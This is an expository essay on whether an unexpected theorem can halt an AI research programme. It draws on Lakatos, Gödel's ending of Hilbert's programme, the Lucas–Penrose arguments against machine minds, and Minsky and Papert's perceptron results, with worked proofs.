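# Can an unexpected theoretical result halt an AI research programme?

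## What it means for a result to halt a research programme

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build machines that do what people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, planning a journey or proving a theorem. Its most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People who forecast when AGI will arrive usually assume that nobody will prove or discover that present methods cannot achieve it. Similar assumptions have failed in other well-supported research. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert and his collaborators set out to prove that mathematics is free of contradiction, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that the kind of proof they wanted does not exist.

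Nearly all of the leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. If the unit outputs 1 only when the sum exceeds 1.5, it computes "and". If the threshold is 0.5 instead, it computes "or". In a large network, a training procedure sets billions of these numbers automatically, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples.

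Developers plan on the expectation that this approach will keep working. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind see "no obviously insurmountable barriers" to progress over roughly the five years to 2030. Much of their case concerns supplies and relies on a study by Sevilla and colleagues, who asked whether a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. They checked electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs to process each batch of examples, and expected none of these to prevent it. This kind of forecast can't account for a proof that nobody has found yet, because it projects forward quantities that an analyst can already look up.

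The DeepMind researchers do state the opposing view, that the current paradigm "will hit a wall" and progress will slow to an indefinite crawl before AI can do severe harm. They accept that much of their safety research would then lose its relevance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives this possibility more weight. It says that the present approach may reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, and that the timing of any plateau will stay hard to predict. Progress stalls in one of the four scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026).

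### Programmes and their hard cores

A research programme is a sustained effort by many people to reach one stated goal using a recognisable family of methods. A result halts a programme if people give up the goal, or if nearly all work on it stops for years. It redirects a programme if work goes on with a changed goal or method. A barrier is anything, proved or discovered, that would stop a programme from reaching its goal by its present methods, so it may redirect the programme without halting it.

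The philosopher Imre Lakatos made "research programme" a technical term to explain why good scientists so often keep working on theories that experiments have contradicted. His *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) divides a programme into a hard core, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of adjustable assumptions around it. In lectures, he illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted orbit. A follower of Newton keeps the law of gravitation and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on the first one. If a bigger telescope doesn't find the small planet, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides it, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that its instruments rest on a bad theory. The law of gravitation belongs to the core, so he doesn't give it up after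 any of these failures, but success at any step would count as a triumph for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a research programme is progressive while its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating when the predictions dry up or keep failing. The standard example of progress is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. In the longer version of his essay, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos allowed that a programme's hard core "may crumble" once the programme stops anticipating new facts. But a degenerating programme can also recover, so he thought an experiment can be called "crucial" only with hindsight.

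His best example of this comes from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number, taking hydrogen as 1. But chlorine's atomic weight was measured at 35.5. In 1860, after long efforts at purification, the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation and gave it up. Another chemist, Marignac, accepted Stas's measurements but thought the experimental methods might be at fault. The doubters had the better evidence for another fifty years. Then Ernest Rutherford's school, working on a different problem in physics, found that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of about three parts of a form weighing 35 to one part of a form weighing 37, which averages 35.5. Stas had measured correctly, but his reason for giving up Prout's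 idea turned out to be wrong.

Lakatos was writing about experiments. A theorem is harder to dispute because it cannot be blamed on faulty instruments. But every theorem rests on premises about methods, inputs and the standard of success, and a programme can often change one of these and continue. It cannot do so when the theorem bears on its stated goal. The hard core of AI research is presumably the belief that a machine can do what a human mind does, while neural networks are a method that researchers could replace. A proof that neural networks cannot reach AGI would be a serious barrier, but on its own it would be a reason to redirect the programme rather than halt it.

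A result is unexpected if the people working on the programme did not foresee it. Some such results come from another field, as Rutherford's did for the chemists. Others answer a question asked for different reasons. Alan Turing was working on the foundations of mathematics when he proved in 1936 that no machine can settle certain questions about machines, and there was no software industry yet for the proof to constrain. A programme's own tools can also produce an unexpected result, as when Gödel used the formal methods that Hilbert had championed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, warn that hindsight leads people to believe that events could not have gone otherwise and that those involved should have known. What the participants wrote beforehand is therefore better evidence of whether they foresaw a result.

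### Kinds of result

The strictest kind of result that can halt a research programme is a proof of logical impossibility, which shows that no method of a stated kind can reach a stated goal. Turing's halting problem is the usual example. Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether that program would ever stop. One could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite of what H predicts. When D is run on its own text, it runs for ever if H returns "stops", and it stops if H returns "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so no such H exists. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that prints one line and ends, and engineers regularly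 analyse real software with tools that sometimes return "don't know".

Computational intractability, where a method exists but takes too long, is weaker and comes up more often in the history of AI. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n, and in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor each time n goes up by one. At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps. Trefethen (2016), in *Inverse Yogiisms*, gives inverting an n-by-n table of numbers as a polynomial problem, with about n³ operations. Every known algorithm for finding a salesman's shortest route through n cities takes exponential time.

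Computer scientists can seldom prove outright that a useful problem needs exponential time, but they can compare problems using a reduction, which is a quick translation of one problem into another. For example, map colouring is the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. It can be translated into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false settings that meet every condition on a list. Each region becomes the condition "red or green or blue", and each border becomes the conditions "not both red", "not both green" and "not both blue". A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for map colouring, so SAT is at least as hard as map colouring.

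NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Most researchers believe that none does (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it, so intractability results usually assume it.

Such a result also usually concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem, and these may be rare. SAT is NP-complete, yet Trefethen points out that SAT solvers are now a standard tool that handles instances with sizes in the thousands and even millions. Sometimes researchers lower the standard of success and accept an approximate answer. For the "max-cut" problem, which asks how to split a network into two groups so that the most links are cut, a polynomial-time method comes within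 13 per cent of the best answer even in the worst case.

Physical limits work differently because they constrain what anyone can build, whatever algorithm they use. Armstrong and colleagues treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that no perpetual motion machine will work. Dynamical limits are similar. Some systems amplify small disturbances so quickly that no feasible measurement allows anyone to predict or steer them for long. A surprising experimental result, such as the measured atomic weight of chlorine, constrains a research programme least, because the next experiment may allow researchers to explain it away.

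Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) give a finer classification in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorting the theorems that bear on AI by mechanism. Their categories include intractability, limits on deduction such as Gödel's and Turing's, trade-offs between goals that cannot all be fully met together, the many theories that fit any finite set of data, and data that cannot distinguish one cause from another. They report that some of the theorems are too specific to be of much use, or carry implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

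Many research programmes stop for reasons other than an unexpected theoretical result. Mendelian genetics disappeared from Soviet biology because Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, persecuted the people who practised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos thought no theory of scientific rationality could explain such a case. The United States Congress cancelled a half-built particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993, largely because of its cost. Societies have also given up some technologies on ethical grounds. These all count as halts, but they are poor evidence about whether a theorem could cause one. Mixed cases, in which a result gives a funder a reason to withdraw, are harder to classify.

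### Four questions for each case

For any programme that faced a result of this kind, we need to establish exactly what the result ruled out, whether the programme needed what was ruled out, who stopped work and why, and what happened afterwards.

An episode from numerical analysis shows why the questions need separate answers. Polynomial interpolation approximates a function by choosing points on its graph and passing a polynomial curve through them. In 1914 Georg Faber proved that no system of points works for every continuous function. As Trefethen tells it, people who tried the method on early computers often ran into trouble, probably because they spaced their points evenly or used unstable algorithms, and Faber's theorem seemed to explain their difficulties. Textbooks from the 1960s to 2000 taught students to distrust the technique. But the theorem covers some very badly behaved functions.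 Interpolation converges if there is a limit to how steep the graph can get, as there is in almost any application, and if the points crowd towards the ends of the interval in a pattern that mathematicians had known for decades. Trefethen calls a statement like Faber's, which is literally true but conveys something false, an "inverse Yogiism", after the baseball player Yogi Berra. The theorem ruled out a universal scheme, which practitioners didn't need. Textbook writers discouraged people from using the method, but it came back, and present-day software routinely uses polynomials with degrees in the thousands.

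His other main example is a theorem Herbert Squire proved in 1933 about how smooth flow between two plates becomes unstable. It led researchers to concentrate on two-dimensional disturbances. But the eigenvalue analysis behind it describes what happens as time goes to infinity. Laboratory flows last for at most about 100 of the relevant time units, and within that time three-dimensional disturbances grow much faster. Similarly, theorems about computation often describe what happens as n goes to infinity.

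Even people who understand a proof can find it hard to see whether the result excludes something the programme needed. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. They observe that this argument, which seems at first to rule out AI altogether, still allows an algorithm that does better than any human in any situation a human would ever encounter, and nobody trying to build AGI needs more than that.

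A result does not have to be discouraging to make researchers leave a subject. In *Theorems that impeded progress* (2019), a discussion that Joseph O'Rourke began on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, one contributor quotes William Thurston on the study of foliations, a topic in geometry. Thurston proved so much so quickly that within a couple of years advisers were telling students to keep away, though he believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained. Another contributor recalls that a premature announcement that the classification of finite simple groups was complete made people lose the desire to work on the subject and left some without jobs.

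That discussion is a useful list of cases, but they are not a representative sample. O'Rourke asked for theorems that had held research back, and offered the perceptron theorems of 1969 as an example from his own experience, so nobody had reason to mention the far larger number of negative theorems that held nothing back. He also wanted misleading endings and set aside lines of research that a theorem had properly closed, which excludes the cases most like a true halt. Several answers appear to be secondhand, since they open with "I have been told" or similar words. These problems matter to anyone who takes the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. The forecast depends on the set of past cases chosen, called the reference class, and the famous cases are remembered because something dramatic happened. The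 record probably also leaves out some real halts, because nobody writes about a programme that a proof stopped in its second year, when it had four members and no funding.

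## Hilbert's programme and Gödel's theorems, 1921–1961

### What Hilbert wanted

Hilbert wanted to defend ordinary mathematics against critics who thought its treatment of infinity was illegitimate. Around 1900, mathematicians had found contradictions in the new theory of infinite sets. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer concluded that mathematicians had to give up much of their standard reasoning about infinite collections, and by 1921 he had won over Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's. Hilbert responded in three talks in Hamburg that summer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he proposed to put all of mathematics into a formal system and prove that nobody could derive a contradiction in it.

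A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements, so a clerk who doesn't understand the symbols can check a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Hilbert assumed the standard axioms of arithmetic were complete. He also hoped for a decision method, a mechanical procedure that would settle any mathematical question.

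The consistency proof had to be "finitary", since a proof that relied on infinite collections would assume what Brouwer disputed. Finitary reasoning deals only with finite strings of signs that a person can survey completely. For example, 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 because writing 11 and then 111 gives the same row of strokes as writing 111 and then 11. Hilbert also allowed the claim that there is a prime between two given numbers, because it abbreviates a finite list of possibilities. He did not allow the claim that a number with some property exists if the claim set no bound on the number, since "one cannot, after all, try out all numbers".

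A formal proof is a finite string of signs, even when it is about infinite sets. Hilbert could therefore hope to show by finitary means that no such string ends in a contradiction.

Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains how Hilbert meant to prove the axioms consistent. Hilbert rewrote each claim that some number has a property A using a special term, which stands for a number that has A if there is one. Suppose a purported proof that 0 is not equal to 0 contains one such term. We replace the term with 0 throughout, so that every line is about particular numbers and can be checked by calculation. If all the axioms used come out true, the proof cannot end in a falsehood, because the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. If an axiom comes out false, it can only be because 0 lacks A and some other number, k, has it. We then test 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, and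 replace the term with the smallest number that has A. This makes all the axioms true, so the purported proof is impossible.

Real proofs contain many of these terms, often nested, and correcting one guess can make another wrong. The procedure has to backtrack, so Hilbert's group also needed to prove that it always ends.

By the late 1920s Hilbert and his collaborators thought they nearly had a consistency proof for analysis (the theory of the real numbers). Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert's, had published a proof for one system of analysis in 1924. It contained an error, but John von Neumann gave a corrected proof for a weaker system, and Ackermann then devised a new procedure. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the consistency of number theory was established and that, for analysis, "the only remaining task consists in the proof of an elementary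 finiteness theorem". Another encouraging result came in 1929, when Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of addition, without multiplication, is complete and decidable.

This confidence rested partly on Ackermann's new procedure, which was also flawed. Von Neumann found the counterexample only after Gödel's theorems had given him a reason to look for one.

### Gödel's argument

In 1930 Kurt Gödel, a young logician in Vienna, tried to help Hilbert's programme by reducing the consistency of analysis to that of arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. For this he needed to define truth for arithmetical statements within arithmetic, and he ran into the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). He concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truths, though it can define what is provable in a given system, so truth and provability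 cannot coincide. Many philosophers around him distrusted the notion of truth, so he rebuilt the argument without it.

Gödel began by coding statements as numbers. If we assign 1 to the symbol "0" and 2 to the symbol "=", we can code the formula "0 = 0" by using these numbers as exponents of successive primes, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a relation between two numbers, like "x is divisible by y" but far longer to write out. Any formal system F with a modest amount of arithmetic can verify by calculation whether the relation holds between two given numbers.

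Gödel then constructed a sentence, G, for which F proves that G holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G. People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable", but strictly it is a statement about whole numbers that contains an arithmetical description of its own code.

If F proved G, some number would code that proof. This can be checked by calculation within F, so F would also prove that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G.

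If F proves the negation of G, it proves that some number codes a proof of G, even though it can also prove, for each particular number, that the number does not code one. Gödel had to assume that this does not happen. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which plain consistency is enough. Either way F is incomplete, which is the first incompleteness theorem. G is also true if F is consistent, since F then contains no proof of it.

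The theorem does not identify any truth that no system can prove. If we add G to F as a new axiom, G has a one-line proof in the enlarged system. But that system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every later enlargement whose axioms a machine can recognise. Some useful theories are exempt from the theorem because they cannot express enough arithmetic. Alfred Tarski showed that two of these, the elementary theory of the real numbers and elementary Euclidean geometry, are complete and decidable.

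The second theorem follows because the argument that a consistent F does not prove G is elementary enough to carry out inside F. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

A system's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one. The lack of such a proof damaged Hilbert's programme because he had restricted consistency proofs to finitary methods. Logicians believed that all the finitary reasoning they had used could be carried out within a small part of systems like F. If they were right, that reasoning could not prove F consistent, since even the whole of F cannot.

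Nobody ruled out the decision method Hilbert hoped for until 1936. Proving that no such method exists requires a general definition of "mechanical method", whereas proving that one exists only requires producing a method that everybody recognises as mechanical. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave general definitions that year, Turing by describing an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and the two definitions were equivalent. Both concluded that no mechanical method decides which statements are theorems of pure logic.

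A later proof of this result is a short reduction of the kind used to compare problems. It uses a weak system of arithmetic that has only seven axioms and no decision method. The seven axioms can be joined into a single sentence, A, and the system proves a statement B exactly when "if A, then B" is a theorem of pure logic. A decision method for logic would therefore also decide this system, which is impossible.

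### How people reacted

Gödel announced the first theorem on 7 September 1930, in a round-table discussion at the end of a conference in Königsberg. Formica (2011), in *Almost von Neumann, Definitely Gödel*, writes that von Neumann was the only mathematician present who took it up. Two days earlier, von Neumann had given the conference's address on Hilbert's programme. He spoke to Gödel privately, and on 20 November he wrote to him that he could prove that the consistency of mathematics is unprovable. Three days before that letter, Gödel had sent off a paper containing the same result. Von Neumann left him the credit and did not publish the result.

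Von Neumann thought the matter was settled. Rédei's *Parallels and Divergencies* quotes his letter of June 1931 to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which said that nothing in Hilbert's aims was false, but that they could not be carried out, and that "this I know only since September 1930". The letter is strong evidence that a leading member of the programme had not foreseen the result that ended it.

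Some logicians had already doubted that mathematics was complete or decidable. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, and Tarski had discussed the possible incompleteness of set theory in 1928, and von Neumann had thought that mathematics might be undecidable. Emil Post in the United States had reached a version of incompleteness by about 1922, but left it unpublished because he was dissatisfied with his own account of what a mechanical method is. These doubts did not concern the consistency proof, which was the part of the programme that Hilbert had declared almost finished.

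Gödel was more cautious than von Neumann. He wrote in his 1931 paper that the second theorem did not contradict Hilbert's viewpoint, because there might be finitary proofs that the formal system could not express. Bernays also considered the question open, and Hilbert proposed a new rule of inference that might have provided such proofs. But Gödel had accepted von Neumann's view by 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there was general agreement from about 1934 that the methods people had accepted as finitary before Gödel could all be carried out in ordinary arithmetic.

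Others resisted for weaker reasons. Ernst Zermelo, an eminent set theorist, attacked the work, apparently without understanding its main concepts. In 1932 Church suggested to Gödel that the theorems would not apply to a system Church had designed. The logicians Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that this system was inconsistent. Serious opposition among logicians ended in 1939, when Hilbert and Bernays published the first detailed proof of the second theorem in their textbook.

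Von Neumann had largely moved on from logic before the Königsberg conference, so Gödel's theorem probably ended any prospect of his returning to the consistency problem rather than driving him out of the field. Rédei traces his interest in quantum mechanics to his time in Göttingen, where he had gone as Hilbert's assistant, and Halmos (1973) gives quantum physics and the related theory of operators as his main subjects from 1926 to 1930. The popular story that he gave up logic because Gödel had humiliated him has some basis, since he later spoke of "how humiliatingly easily" his views on absolute mathematical truth had changed.

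### What stopped and what continued

Gödel, Church and Turing ruled out completeness, a general decision method and a finitary proof of consistency for any system that contains ordinary arithmetic. The finitary proof of consistency was the programme's stated goal. Hilbert's followers could not rescue the programme by allowing stronger methods of proof, because a proof that relied on the infinite would not have answered Brouwer. Mathematicians gave up the goal, so the programme halted in the strict sense.

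A few philosophers dispute this. Michael Detlefsen argues that Gödel's formula for "F is consistent" is only one candidate, and that F may be able to prove others that express consistency equally well. F can prove some alternative formulas. Rosser, for example, in effect counted a statement as provable only if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number refutes it. Under this definition, F can prove that it never proves a contradiction. But the definition itself rules out the contradictions that worried Hilbert, so such a proof gives no reassurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilbert would probably not have accepted such notions of provability.

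Work on consistency proofs continued with a different aim. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using one principle that goes beyond that arithmetic. The principle concerns how to show that a procedure always ends, the problem that Hilbert's group had left open. The usual way is to give each stage a weight and show that the weight keeps falling. If the weights are whole numbers, the procedure must stop, because whole numbers cannot keep falling for ever.

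Zach shows how to extend this to pairs of numbers, ranked by the first number and then by the second. The next step down from (2, 1) might be to (1, 1000), after which the second number can fall up to 1000 times before the first falls again. But the first number can fall only twice, and while it stays the same the second can fall only finitely many times, so the descent still ends. The same reasoning works for triples, quadruples and so on, and all of it is finitary.

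Hilbert's substitution procedure needs a much longer ordering, of length ε₀ (epsilon-zero). If ω is the length of the sequence of whole numbers, ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The weights are still finite strings of symbols, and a machine can compute which of two is smaller, but ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that every descending sequence of them ends. Gentzen assumed that it does, called the principle "indisputable", and derived the consistency of arithmetic from it. In Zach's account, this assumption reintroduces the infinite.

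For arithmetic, then, the substitution procedure always works eventually. Hilbert's group had a sound strategy for removing the infinite from any particular proof. They lacked only a finitary proof that the strategy never fails, and no such proof is possible.

Later logicians took up more limited versions of the programme, asking how much of mathematics can be justified by restricted methods. In "reverse mathematics", which Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed, researchers work out which axioms a given theorem needs, and often it needs surprisingly few. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that the bulk of classical analysis can be developed in theories that prove no more about whole numbers than ordinary arithmetic does. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, credits the original programme with many partial successes of this kind, even though it cannot be carried out as Hilbert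 conceived it. Mathematicians outside logic, who had never been waiting for a consistency proof, mostly carried on as before.

The definitions that Church and Turing needed for their negative answer became the basis of the theory of computation. Turing's paper included a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine when given a description of it. This is the principle of the programmable computer. Some of the theory that AI research later depended on therefore came from the failure of Hilbert's programme.

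### The same theorem against machine minds

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that "minds cannot be explained as machines". If he was right, no computer program could achieve the most ambitious goal of AI research.

Lucas's argument has three premises. A machine that produces mathematical statements by fixed rules is equivalent to a formal system. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true. So the human can do something the machine cannot. Since the same reasoning applies to every machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

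Turing had already replied to this argument in 1950, in his essay on whether machines can think. He accepted that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all. But he argued that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free from similar limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that outdoing one machine on such a question doesn't mean outdoing all machines, since another might answer it correctly. For instance, a second machine with the first one's Gödel sentence among its axioms proves that sentence immediately.

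The third premise is the weakest. Gödel proved only that the sentence G is true if the system is consistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. The machine can prove "if this system is consistent, then G" as well as Lucas can. To know that G is true, a human must first know that the system is consistent, and the history of Hilbert's programme shows that people are unreliable judges of consistency. Church was one of the best logicians alive, and he could not see that his own system was inconsistent.

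The physicist Roger Penrose defended similar conclusions in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and argued that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. The second book contains a version meant to avoid the difficulty about consistency. Suppose that a system F captures everything a mathematician could establish, and that the mathematician knows this. Trusting their own reasoning, the mathematician concludes that everything F proves is true, and therefore that F is consistent. The same reasoning applies if we add the supposition to F as an axiom. The mathematician can then see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true, but that system cannot prove it, even though it was supposed to capture the mathematician's reasoning.

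The problem with Penrose's argument is its appeal to mathematicians' trust in their own soundness. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then also prove its own consistency. A mathematician who was a machine might feel sure of their own soundness but could not establish it. The argument requires that mathematicians can establish it, which is close to assuming that they are not machines.

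More careful writers drew weaker conclusions. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might well be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He believed the first, but recognised that his theorems were compatible with either.

Armstrong and colleagues identify another assumption in Lucas's argument. His first premise treats a real computer program as a "logically omniscient" formal agent, which instantly proves everything its axioms imply, rather than as something like a human being. Human beings hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, and some systems of logic are designed to tolerate contradictions in the same way. This objection seems to me the more useful one for neural networks. A network's arithmetic follows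 exact rules, but the sentences it produces are not theorems of a consistent system. It can make a false statement or contradict itself even when every multiplication is correct.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Lucas put no limit on what an intelligent machine could do, so it is unclear how to test his conclusion. They derive a testable but much weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail. They still come up in debates about AGI, and Bui (2025) discusses them in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* while arguing that neural networks cannot reach AGI at any scale. But Gödel's theorem did not lead AI researchers to give up their goal or change their methods. They needed only a machine that could reason roughly as well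 as a person, which did not require the finitary consistency proof that Hilbert had needed.

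## Perceptrons and the theorems of Minsky and Papert, 1957–1986

The best-known story of a theorem stopping AI research concerns *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. In the usual version, they proved that neural networks cannot compute some very simple functions, researchers and funders abandoned the approach, and it recovered only in 1986, when a new method made it possible to train larger networks. The theorems are correct, but two of the three main American groups had given up neural networks by about 1966, and the theorems did not cover the larger networks those groups had been trying to train.

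### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, published his first report on the perceptron in 1957. He meant the perceptron as a simplified model of how a brain learns to recognise things. His group then built one, the Mark 1, which filled a room. Olazaran (1991) describes it in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based on interviews and archives. An image fell on 400 light sensors, which were connected by fixed wires, laid largely at random, to 512 "association units". Each unit took signals from at most 40 sensors and fired if enough of them were active. The association units were connected to eight output units through adjustable weights, each of which was a variable resistor with its own small motor.

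Only the connections to the output units could learn. The trainer showed the machine an image and compared each output with the right answer. If an output unit was right, nothing changed. If it stayed silent when it should have fired, the weights on its active connections went up by a fixed amount, and if it fired when it should have stayed silent, they went down. Suppose we want a unit with two inputs, a threshold of 0.5 and both weights at 0 to learn "or". When we show it (1, 0), its total is 0 and it wrongly stays silent, so we add 1 to the first weight. When we show it (0, 1), it is wrongly silent again, so we add 1 to the second. It now answers correctly for all four possible inputs. The threshold can learn in the same way if we treat it as the weight of an extra input that is always on.

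In 1960 Rosenblatt published the perceptron convergence theorem, which concerns a rule for correcting a perceptron's adjustable weights. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, the rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts from, provided that every example keeps coming up. A standard proof treats the weights as an arrow and compares it with an arrow that works. Every correction moves the weights at least a fixed distance in the direction of the working arrow, so after k corrections their length is at least proportional to k. But the rule corrects the weights only when they give a wrong answer, and this limits their length to growing at most in proportion to √k. Since k eventually outgrows any multiple of √k, the corrections must stop.

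In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the project, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after one further step that he admitted was difficult, translate speech as they heard it. He later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The demonstration, however, was a simulation on an IBM computer, which learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of the field and was correct in 97 trials out of 100. As Olazaran points out, the perceptron judged similarity by how far two images overlapped on the sensors. It therefore could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both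 had appeared at random on either side.

### What one layer cannot compute

Minsky had known Rosenblatt at school and had worked on neural networks himself. He did not believe the convergence theorem at first. Once he accepted it, he began to ask which problems a perceptron could not solve with any setting of its weights.

The smallest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit computes XOR with weights a and b, and fires when the weighted sum is at least t. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

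- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 < t.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so a ≥ t.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so b ≥ t.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so a + b < t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights and threshold satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output allows the network to compute XOR. Suppose this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. With a = b = 1 and t = 0.5, the input (1, 1) produces 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output unit does not fire, and the other three cases are unaffected. Researchers knew this long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and added that a network with several layers can compute any function.

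Minsky and Papert proved something more general about machines in which a first layer of fixed units, each connected to some of the pixels in an image, feeds one output unit through adjustable weights. There may be any number of first-layer units, and each may compute any yes-or-no function of its own pixels. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the image. Its order is the smallest number k for which some such machine always answers correctly with each first-layer unit connected to at most k pixels. "Or" has order 1 and XOR has order 2. Minsky and Papert thought parallel machines were interesting only if they could combine local evidence into a global answer, so they asked which predicates have an order that stays fixed as the image grows.

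Minsky and Papert proved that parity, the question of whether the number of black pixels is odd, has order n for n pixels, so at least one first-layer unit must be connected to every pixel. XOR is parity for two pixels. No unit in the Mark 1 could be connected to more than a tenth of the pixels. Liu (2023) goes through the proof in *Reading Perceptrons*, showing how it turns the question into one about polynomials.

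We first replace each first-layer unit with a weighted sum of "masks", units that fire only when every pixel in a given set is black. For instance, the XOR of pixels x and y equals x + y − 2xy, where xy is the mask for the pair. No mask needs more pixels than the unit it helps replace. Shuffling the pixels does not change the parity of an image, so if one set of weights works, every shuffled version also works, and so does their average, in which masks of the same size have the same weight.

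In an image with t black pixels, the number of masks of size 2 that fire is t(t − 1)/2, the number of pairs of black pixels. The number of masks of size i that fire is a polynomial in t of degree i. The total reaching the output unit is therefore a polynomial in t, and its degree is at most the size of the largest mask. The total must be below the threshold when t is 0, at or above it when t is 1, below it again when t is 2, and so on up to n. It therefore crosses the threshold n times, which only a polynomial of degree n or more can do, so the largest mask must contain all n pixels.

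Such a machine would also need enormous weights. For its totals on odd and even images to differ by at least 1, the averaged weight on the largest mask must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of sensors. The Mark 1 had 400 sensors, so the minimum would be about 10¹²⁰.

A figure is connected if its black pixels form a single piece. If each first-layer unit is connected only to pixels within a small circle, a version of the XOR argument shows that the machine cannot detect connectedness. Suppose a figure has three long parallel lines, with a short link at each end that joins the middle line to either the upper or the lower one. If both links go up, the lower line is separate and the figure is in two pieces, so the total must be below the threshold. Moving either link down on its own connects the figure, so it must raise the total to the threshold or beyond. Because no unit covers both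 ends, moving both links down raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The total then passes the threshold, even though the upper line is now separate and the figure is again in two pieces.

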